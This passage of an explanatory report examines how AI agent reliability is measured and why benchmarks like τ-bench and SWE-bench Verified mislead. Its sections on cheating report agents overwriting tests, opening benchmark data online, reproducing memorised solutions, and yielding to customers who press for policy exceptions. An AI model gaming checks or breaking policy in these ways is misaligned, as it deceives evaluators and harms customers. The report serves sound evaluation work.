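The manager could also split the job into four batches of ten. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting tasks, and estimate that it could raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. This estimate is too high because every piece has to succeed. If each of four pieces has a 92.9% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 74%, which is lower than the 79.8% without splitting.

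Splitting helps if somebody checks each batch and fixes any errors before the next one starts. Rerunning a failed batch may not be enough. If a rerun succeeds 23% of the time, as it did for GPT-6 Astra after one failure on ShellBench, the chance of getting all forty receipts right rises only from 81% to 85%. The manager would do better to correct the failed batch herself.

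## Does an agent hold up when conditions change, and does it know when it will fail?

An agent that handles forty receipts in a test may still fail in ordinary use when a colleague words the request differently, an update renames the spreadsheet's columns, or the finance software times out. The office manager needs an agent that copes with such changes, or at least warns her when it hasn't. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models for both abilities. They also measured how consistent the agents were and how much harm their failures did.

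### Twelve metrics

The researchers took their four aspects of reliability from industries where failures can kill people. US aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, and sensors have to work in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. The US nuclear regulator has modelled thousands of ways a reactor can fail. Aviation also has a target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The researchers measure each aspect with metrics that run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

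| Aspect | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Repeated runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Repeated runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls vary little between runs |
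| Robustness | Faults | The agent succeeds as often when its tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | It succeeds as often when data formats and field names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | It succeeds as often when the request is in different words |
| Predictability | Calibration | Its stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | It is more confident about its successes than its failures |
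| Predictability | Brier score | Its confidence is close to 100% for successes and 0% for failures |
| Limited harm | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| Limited harm | Severity | The broken rules do little damage |

Two runs can contain the same mix of actions in a different order. Suppose an agent has to read three receipts and edit a spreadsheet for each one. In one run it reads all three receipts and then makes three edits. In another it makes an edit after reading each receipt. Both runs contain three reads and three edits, so the mix scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in six steps, so the order scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

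The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes limited harm and uses only the Brier score for predictability.

### How the researchers changed the conditions

The researchers tested the agents on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026.

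According to the study's protocol, each agent tried every task five times under normal conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- For the prompt test, GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- For the fault test, a program made calls to tools and models fail with a probability of 0.2, mostly through timeouts, server errors and refusals due to too many requests.
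- For the environment test, a program changed formats and names without changing the content. A flight's departure time might turn from "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM", and the field "flight_number" into "flightNumber".

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the trajectories for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

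### Two years of small gains

Reliability improved slightly over 24 months, and by less than accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes it easier for agents to behave consistently, whereas an agent searching the open web can go wrong in more ways.

The study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the scores. The table shows six of the agents. The figures also appear on Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and its *Provider* page for Google.

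| Agent | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.70 | 12.9% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.81 | 52.5% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.81 | 33.2% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 62.8% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.86 | 76.2% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 79.2% | 0.84 |

Gains in accuracy and reliability are hard to compare because Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, fails most of its tasks but already scores about 0.7 for reliability. Later models therefore had less room to improve on reliability. From Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model, average accuracy rose from 16.7% to 80.0%, which is 76% of the way to a perfect score. Average reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.85, which is 52% of the way. By this measure, reliability still improved more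 slowly than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

Most of that gain came from predictability, which rose from 0.43 to 0.81. Consistency rose from 0.72 to 0.77 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97.

Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Standard GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.5 (0.72 against 0.79), but nearly all of that difference comes from robustness. Their consistency and predictability scores differ by at most 0.02. The tracker doesn't yet cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the trend could have changed since May.

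### Testing the consistency score

For each task, the evaluator finds the share p of runs that succeeded and calculates:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeded every time or failed every time, 0.36 if one run differed from the other four, and 0.04 if the split was three to two. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. The preprint's formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

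The corrected score is still too generous. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, which is as inconsistent as an agent can be. Its true score is 0. But in five runs it will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck, and sometimes only once or never, so its measured score averages 0.2. The erratic agent from the receipts example, with an 80% chance on every folder, has a true score of 0.36 and would get about 0.49. If C is the measured average, an evaluator can remove this error for five runs with a simple correction:

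corrected score = (5C − 1) / 4

The Princeton researchers prefer the uncorrected formula because it describes only the runs that took place. But an employer deciding whether to rely on an agent next month needs an estimate of how other runs would turn out.

The τ-bench scores may exaggerate consistency even more, because they appear to come from three runs of each task. With three runs, an agent that succeeds half the time would average an outcome consistency of 0.33. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks, three times each). Five runs of each task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives 79.5%. The published outcome consistency of 0.829 also fits three runs but not five.

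Three runs of 26 tasks can't reveal small differences between agents. GPT-5.5's score means that it had mixed results on five tasks. By the same measure, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six (0.795, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page) and Claude 3 Haiku on seven (0.761, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page). Each model differs from the next by one task, so these results are weak evidence about whether newer models are more consistent.

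The formula also gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. The researchers intended this, because they wanted to measure consistency independently of accuracy, and an employer can plan around consistent failure. But it makes weak agents look good. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku ties for the highest outcome consistency of all 15 agents, at 0.84, while completing 12.9% of the tasks. A fault in the harness can also raise the score. Until the researchers fixed it, the GAIA harness lacked a component for reading Excel files, so agents failed every task that required reading them, and failing a task every time counts as perfect consistency.

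Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Steady failure could explain part of this finding too. An employer would learn more from the chance that an agent succeeds again after one success, which follows from the accuracy and the corrected consistency score:

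chance of repeating a success = 1 − (1 − corrected score) / (4 × accuracy)

| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of repeating a success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 94% |

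The last column assumes five runs per task. With three runs, the chances would be one to eight points lower. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same consistency score, but Gemini, the newer model, is far more likely to repeat a success. By this measure, consistency has improved considerably in two years. GPT-5.5 still fails to repeat one success in five, which is a lot for an agent that works without review.

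An agent's cost, time and number of calls also vary when it repeats a task. The resource score measures this variation as e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of these quantities as a share of their average. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average, and 0.84 on τ-bench, which corresponds to about 17%.

### New wording, broken tools and changed formats

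The three robustness metrics compare accuracy with and without the disturbance:

robustness = disturbed accuracy / normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally and 72% after someone rewords the requests, its prompt robustness is 72/80, or 0.90. The score is capped at 1 so that an agent can't exceed it by getting lucky on the reworded requests.

Agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats but less well with rewording. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for tool faults, and all scored at least 0.91 for changed formats. Their scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a timeout seems more serious than a typo.

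The fault test is much milder than the probability of 0.2 suggests, however. When the program makes a call fail, it retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

So only about 2% of calls return an error, and an agent making ten calls has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one. High scores are therefore weak evidence that agents handle faults well. AGIBenchmark's unclear status messages may be a better test, since agents often carried on despite them. GPT-5.2 was the exception to the high scores on GAIA, scoring 0.62 even with so few visible faults.

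The format test is also limited. The researchers acknowledge that it leaves out new versions of a tool, reorganised databases and redesigned documents, which cause many of the problems in real offices. On GAIA, the format test also alters the question, so it overlaps with the prompt test. In one example, it adds "Please" and "Thank you" to the question and removes the capital letters.

Sensitivity to wording is the more convincing result, and it varies with the type of task. For robustness to rewording, GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on τ-bench and 0.91 on GAIA, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 on τ-bench and 0.73 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline request leads to a small number of possible tool calls however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can start a different web search.

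Some of the effect may come from changes in meaning rather than wording. GPT-4o was supposed to keep the meaning of each task unchanged when rewriting it, but the published examples show that it didn't always. In one example, from a style of rewriting not used for the main results, a passenger's three checked bags become "three total", which could include hand luggage. In another, from the style used for the main results, the new question mentions Paris, although the agent was supposed to work out the city itself. Such rewrites can make a task harder or easier, and the resulting change in the agent's performance doesn't measure its sensitivity to wording.

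The office manager can run a cleaner test herself. She could ask three colleagues to write the expenses request in their own words, check that the three versions mean the same thing, and give the agent the same folder with each. She should also run the original request several times, because the results might differ between runs even when the wording stays the same.

### Confidence that matches results

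An agent that sometimes fails is much easier to use if it flags the jobs it got wrong. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a chatbot on Air Canada's website, which falsely told a customer that he could claim a discount for a funeral trip after travelling and gave no sign that it might be wrong. He bought a full-price ticket, the airline refused him the discount, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

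**Calibration** measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The evaluator groups tasks by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. If an agent is 90% confident about a group of tasks and completes 55% of them, the gap is 35 percentage points, or 0.35. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of tasks.

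**Discrimination** measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The evaluator pairs each success with each failure and calculates the fraction of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. An agent scores 1 if every success had higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 if its confidence is unrelated to success and ties count as half.

The **Brier score** depends on both. For each task, the evaluator squares the difference between the stated confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

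Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Many textbooks leave out the "1 −", so that lower is better.

The steady agent gets 80 ordinary folders right and 20 folders with foreign currency wrong. The table shows how it would score with four ways of stating its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% for every folder | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
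| 80% for every folder | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 60% for ordinary folders, 40% for foreign ones | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 95% for ordinary folders, 10% for foreign ones | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

If the agent says it is 80% confident about every folder, it is perfectly calibrated, but the manager still has to check all 100. If it instead says 60% for the folders it got right and 40% for those it got wrong, it is badly calibrated, but she can find every error by checking the 20 folders with the lower figure. Both sets of estimates score 0.84 on the Brier metric, the only one of the three metrics that counts towards overall reliability. An employer who wants to know which jobs to check should look at discrimination first.

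The study found that calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.5 stood out for its calibration on GAIA, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently understated its chances of success on that benchmark. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

The GAIA scores show how much of this progress comes from higher accuracy alone. The last column gives the Brier score an agent would get if it stated its average success rate as its confidence on every task. For an accuracy of a, that score is 1 − a(1 − a).

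| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score for stating the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
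| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Of these six, only GPT-5.5 clearly did better than an agent that gives the same well-chosen confidence level every time. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would get a calibration score equal to its accuracy, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's score almost exactly matches its accuracy. It may therefore score higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro only because it is right more often. GPT-5.2 is right about a third of the time but scores 0.81 on calibration, so its confidence did reflect its low accuracy.

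Every agent tested on τ-bench was overconfident. For most models, setting aside the results with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest no more than setting aside results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. GPT-5.5 had a higher discrimination score on τ-bench than GPT-5.2 (0.72 versus 0.57), but it failed only about 16 runs, so a few odd ratings could change its score noticeably.

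The researchers asked the agent how confident it was after it had finished the work. This helps the manager decide which folders to check, but it comes too late to stop the agent from posting a wrong amount. The researchers chose this method because anyone can use it, while other methods require access to the model's internal calculations, a second model as judge, or a large set of labelled results.

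None of these scores directly rewards an agent for stopping. Pan and colleagues argue that an agent behaves reliably when it notices a gap in its reasoning and refers the job to a person, and that evaluators should count this as a success. GAIA counts only the right answer as a success, so an agent fails the task whether it says it couldn't find the answer or invents one. An agent that says it couldn't find the answer can earn credit only through a low confidence rating.

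### Why harm stays outside the average

To measure harm on τ-bench, the model judge checked whether the agent had changed a booking without permission, charged or refunded a wrong amount, skipped an identity check, or let a customer talk it out of the airline's policy. Each violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity, and only the worst violation in a task counts. The study then multiplies how often violations happen by how bad they are:

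harm = violation rate × average severity

safety score = 1 − harm

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs, with an average severity of 0.6. Its harm is 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.038, which gives a safety score of 1 − 0.038, or 0.962. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher, at 0.968, a difference of about one run. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64.1% of runs with an average severity of 0.7, for a safety score of 0.551. Recent models broke far fewer rules than old ones. Wrong amounts were the most common violation in every model.

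Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of overall reliability because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99, and averaging that with the other three aspects would usually raise the total. Including safety would raise GPT-5.5's overall score on τ-bench from 0.89 to 0.90. The researchers recommend treating any decline in safety as a reason not to use the agent, however good its other scores are.

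This is the right decision, but the safety score has the same weakness. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that breaks a minor rule in 4%. With 100 folders a month, the first agent would cause about one catastrophe a month. The office manager needs to see the number of severe violations separately, as the study reports it for τ-bench.

The weights are debatable too. The judge's instructions classify leaks of personal data and corrupted records as "high" severity, but the calculation gives most of them a weight of only 0.5 and reserves full weight for the most extreme cases, such as destructive operations and lost data. Also, 26 tasks are too few to establish how often rare disasters happen, let alone to show that an agent meets a target like aviation's.

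### Objections to the study

Rabanser and colleagues think it's too early to claim that greater capability makes reliability redundant, because today's models are far from perfect. Their own data partly support the claim, though, since the six most reliable agents on Princeton's combined ranking are also the six most accurate. Accuracy still isn't enough to choose among those six. Gemini 3.5 Flash is the most accurate, but its confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong.

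Critics could also argue that consistency is sometimes undesirable. Someone who asks for advertising ideas doesn't want the same list every time, and an agent that can take several routes may get around an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest leaving out the metrics that don't suit the job. Leaving some out would make little difference for GPT-5.5 on GAIA, because its consistency scores for outcomes, actions and resources are all close to 0.6.

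The narrow range of tests is a more serious limitation. The study covers two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and changing the harness alone moved a typical model's ShellBench score by about eight points. The researchers plan to test widely used harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. They also acknowledge that a model judge is not fully reliable and want humans to validate the safety scores. The judge, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the newest agents it assessed, so it may miss their subtler violations.

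The researchers warn that setting the temperature to zero removes some randomness and may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. It can also lower accuracy, as it did for DeepSWE-preview.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't estimate that probability because, they argue, nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure for a general-purpose agent, which requests it will receive or how its surroundings will change. They argue that measuring behaviour now will help settle these questions. Their reasoning is sound for an agent that might be asked to do anything, but it applies much less to one that processes expense reports for a single firm, where the office manager can define a failure, list the kinds of folder she receives and estimate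 the probability directly.

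## Can the benchmark itself be trusted?

Every measure of reliability depends on knowing which runs succeeded. If the office manager's "correct" copy of the spreadsheet contains a wrong amount, an agent that reads the receipt accurately will fail every time, and repeating the test only makes the wrong result look more certain. A faulty test can also pass bad work. τ-bench had both problems, so Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks.

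### Wrong answer keys and unclear tasks

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked τ-bench's answer keys against the policies agents must follow, and corrected 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another key required the agent to charge a customer for two bags that should have been free.

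Other tasks were unclear. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file, and the test accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline requests and 53 of the 115 shop requests lacked details of this kind.

The errors limited even a perfect agent to an estimated 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. The airline limit is higher than the 52% we might expect from 24 faulty tasks, probably because some of the corrections concern only the order of the agent's actions or unnecessary searches. Those shouldn't affect the score when a program compares the final state of the database.

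With the corrected airline tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking's from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 went from last of the three to first. With only 50 tasks, luck could affect which model leads, but GPT-5's gain of 34 points is too large for luck to explain. The researchers also rewrote the requests to make them clearer, which may account for some of the gain.

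Mistakes of this kind also appear in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made the right changes and added up the two remaining flights, $402 + $306 = $708. It failed because the total in the answer key was $1,628, which included reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

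### What the errors did to reliability scores

Princeton lists scores for 13 agents on the 26 airline tasks without known errors, and a second leaderboard covers all 50. The averages are:

| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 tasks without known errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Rabanser and colleagues explain that calibration improved because a wrong answer key makes a justifiably confident agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent is 90% confident about every task and completes 80% of them, a gap of 10 points. If wrong answer keys cause half of its successes to be scored as failures, its measured success rate falls to 40% and the gap grows to 50 points.

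Consistency didn't always rise, probably because an agent graded against a wrong answer key often fails every run, which still counts as perfect consistency. These leaderboards appear to use the preprint's formula, which credits a task only if all its runs have the same outcome. If both leaderboards cover the same agents, the averages imply that agents passed about 25% of their runs on the 24 faulty tasks and 62% on the others. But in both groups, about half of the tasks had the same outcome in every run.

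Robustness didn't reliably improve either, probably because a task that always fails lowers normal and disturbed accuracy by the same proportion.

The rise in safety is harder to explain, because the safety judge checks the trajectory for broken rules regardless of the answer key. The faulty tasks may have given agents more opportunities to break a rule, for example when customers demanded compensation. In that case, part of the improvement comes from an easier set of tasks.

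Wrong answer keys have an even larger effect on pass^k, which requires every run to succeed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the same 50 tasks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and found flaws in 25. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both 20.8% of 50 and 40.0% of 25 are about ten tasks, which is almost exactly what we would see if no agent had passed a flawed task in all five runs.

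Kirgis and colleagues found many of the same problems as the earlier audit, which they learned of only after finishing their own, and this makes both audits more credible. However, they started with tasks that nearly every agent failed. This is a good way to find answer keys that reject correct work, but it can miss graders that accept bad work, so even the corrected scores may be too high.

### Graders that pass bad work

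An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. Some customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that never replies passes these tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that this beats the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. Four of the 13 agents on Princeton's leaderboard for all 50 tasks also scored below 38%. If a perfect agent could reach only about 70%, the test had a range of about 32 points between no skill and perfect skill.

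Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such faults. It separates two conditions that a good test has to meet:

- **Task validity** means that an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the test is supposed to measure.
- **Outcome validity** means that the grader passes a run if, and only if, the agent completed the task.

If the receipts folder also contains the correct copy of the spreadsheet, the test lacks task validity, because an agent can copy the answers without reading a receipt. If the grader checks only the total, the test lacks outcome validity, because errors in two amounts can cancel out. Some faults fit under either heading. For example, Zhu and colleagues classify the do-nothing problem as a fault in the task in one place and as a fault in the outcome check in another.

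Of ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short in how they reported results. The table shows the size of some of the errors.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving a task |
| τ-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes impossible tasks | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
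| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the input's values but not its shape or layout in memory | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The graders accepted irrelevant additions and some empty replies | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace the files in it without the password, for instance with a test that always passes. This doesn't mean that any published score was obtained this way. The 100% and 38% figures are scores an agent could get without skill, while the figures for KernelBench and OSWorld come from checking the work of real agents. Readers can therefore infer little about the error in a typical score from the headline finding of errors of up to 100%.

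The do-nothing problem still affects τ²-bench. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on 24 airline tasks, the benchmark's grader can't distinguish a correct run from one that does nothing. *Veritas* considered only 89 of the 146 airline and banking tasks it examined good enough for its later experiments.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also become less useful over time. **Saturation** happens when the best agents score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. **Contamination** happens when a model's training data contains the tasks or their solutions, so it may reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the task. OpenAI cited slowing progress and contamination when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

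OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features the task had not asked for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

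One task was to write a program that reads a certain kind of label in Python code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the task description, so a working solution that used any other name failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set. If the rest were sound, an agent that failed all 82 would score at most 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% was already close to the limit.

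GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. The model's reasoning cited a later version of Django that had introduced a parameter with this name. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, and all three reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions for some tasks. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

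As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and 731 public problems. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An audit by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

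If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound. The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), so at least 105 of those must have been broken. Tests that accept incomplete fixes could account for about 69 of these passes. On the other broken tasks, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI named no replacement but called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

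A model can cheat by copying a solution during a run, even if it never saw the task in training. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute measured cheating in tests of leading models. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes attempted it, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates as 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

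### Reading the trajectories

A trajectory can show whether an agent did the work or found a shortcut. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard keeps trajectories as well as scores. The trajectories showed that some web agents had opened the benchmark's own data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In other runs, agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount.

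Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking whether suspicious behaviour occurs in successful or failed runs. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs and looks for the answers online in ten. If all ten of those runs failed, the cheating didn't raise its score, but if they all passed, the agent may have earned only 50 of its 60 passes.

Trajectories can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 on the cleaned τ-bench tasks, but on tasks where the customer pressed for an exception to the policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

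A test is meant to predict future work, so it matters how the agent reached its result. An agent that finds the answer online during a test won't be able to do the same at work, because the office manager's correct spreadsheet won't be online. In real work, it is fair to judge only the result if the shortcut is allowed and will still be available next time.

A more serious objection is that reading trajectories takes a lot of work. They can run to a million tokens, so evaluators usually have a model read them, and its mistakes and biases then affect the audit. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one behaviour is easier than doing the whole task, and that reading a few trajectories closely is more useful than doing extra runs. They don't measure this trade-off, but they are clearly right about τ-bench, where no number of extra runs would have corrected a wrong answer key.

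### Private and renewed tasks

Keeping tasks private makes contamination less likely, and OpenAI now favours this approach. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the answers. Cuadron and colleagues could find the errors in τ-bench only because its tasks were public. A benchmark's makers can publish a sample of the tasks, as Agents' Last Exam does, and let an independent auditor see the rest in confidence.

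Another option is to keep changing the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that can generate new versions of a task, for example with different field names or injected faults. The office manager could change the amounts on the receipts before each test so that a memorised total no longer passes. She would also have to change the answer key, and she could make mistakes when doing so.

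Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, recommend freezing a benchmark's environment on release, because changes to live websites broke 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks. Benchmark makers can follow both recommendations by freezing each version and releasing a new one from time to time. But a change in score between versions may then come from the tasks rather than the agent.

### Checking the graders again

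Independent experts can regrade a sample of runs and compare their verdicts with the benchmark's. But experts can miss faults. Three engineers had approved each of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that later turned out to be broken. The later audit had the advantage of starting from tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed. For SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers reviewed only 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the estimate of 30% excludes any faults in the other 445.

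An easier method is to give the grader work whose quality the evaluator already knows. *Veritas* tested graders with reference solutions, runs that did nothing and runs with small errors. In its set-up, the reference solution failed the official tests on 22 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. These tasks may work elsewhere, but any agent tested in that set-up would have failed them, however good it was.

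The office manager could test her grader with four spreadsheets. The grader should reject the untouched original and an otherwise correct copy with one amount changed. It should accept the correct copy and one that flags missing receipts in a different but equally clear way.

### Publishing runs, cost and harness

Zhu and colleagues' checklist also covers reporting. They ask benchmark makers to publish their data and code, measure uncertainty, compare agents with simple baselines and explain known faults. For eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed, the makers didn't acknowledge weaknesses in the design.

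*Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives an example of how a benchmark can follow the checklist. Its agents try to improve scientific machine-learning models without seeing the final test data. A separate agent calculates the score, and another checks every trajectory for cheating. The paper reports the variation between runs and acknowledges that it has no comparison with human researchers. All of this is self-reported, and having a safeguard doesn't show that it works.

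A score should also be reported with the harness and budget used. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and notes there that it greatly improved its harness in February 2026, so a higher score after that date may not mean a better model. It also uses only 484 of the 500 tasks. The budget matters because some agents do better with more tokens. An employer who can afford only a tenth of the benchmark's per-task budget for each job shouldn't expect the published success rate.

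### What to check before believing a score

- What would an agent that does nothing score?
- Has someone other than the benchmark's makers checked the answer keys, including those for tasks that every agent fails?
- Could the model have seen the tasks in training, or found the answers during the run?
- Did anyone read trajectories from successful runs as well as failed ones?
- If a model judge graded the work, how often did people agree with it?
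- Which model, harness, effort setting and budget produced the score?
- How many tasks and repeated runs is the score based on, and what is its margin of error?

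## What do records of real use show that tests do not?

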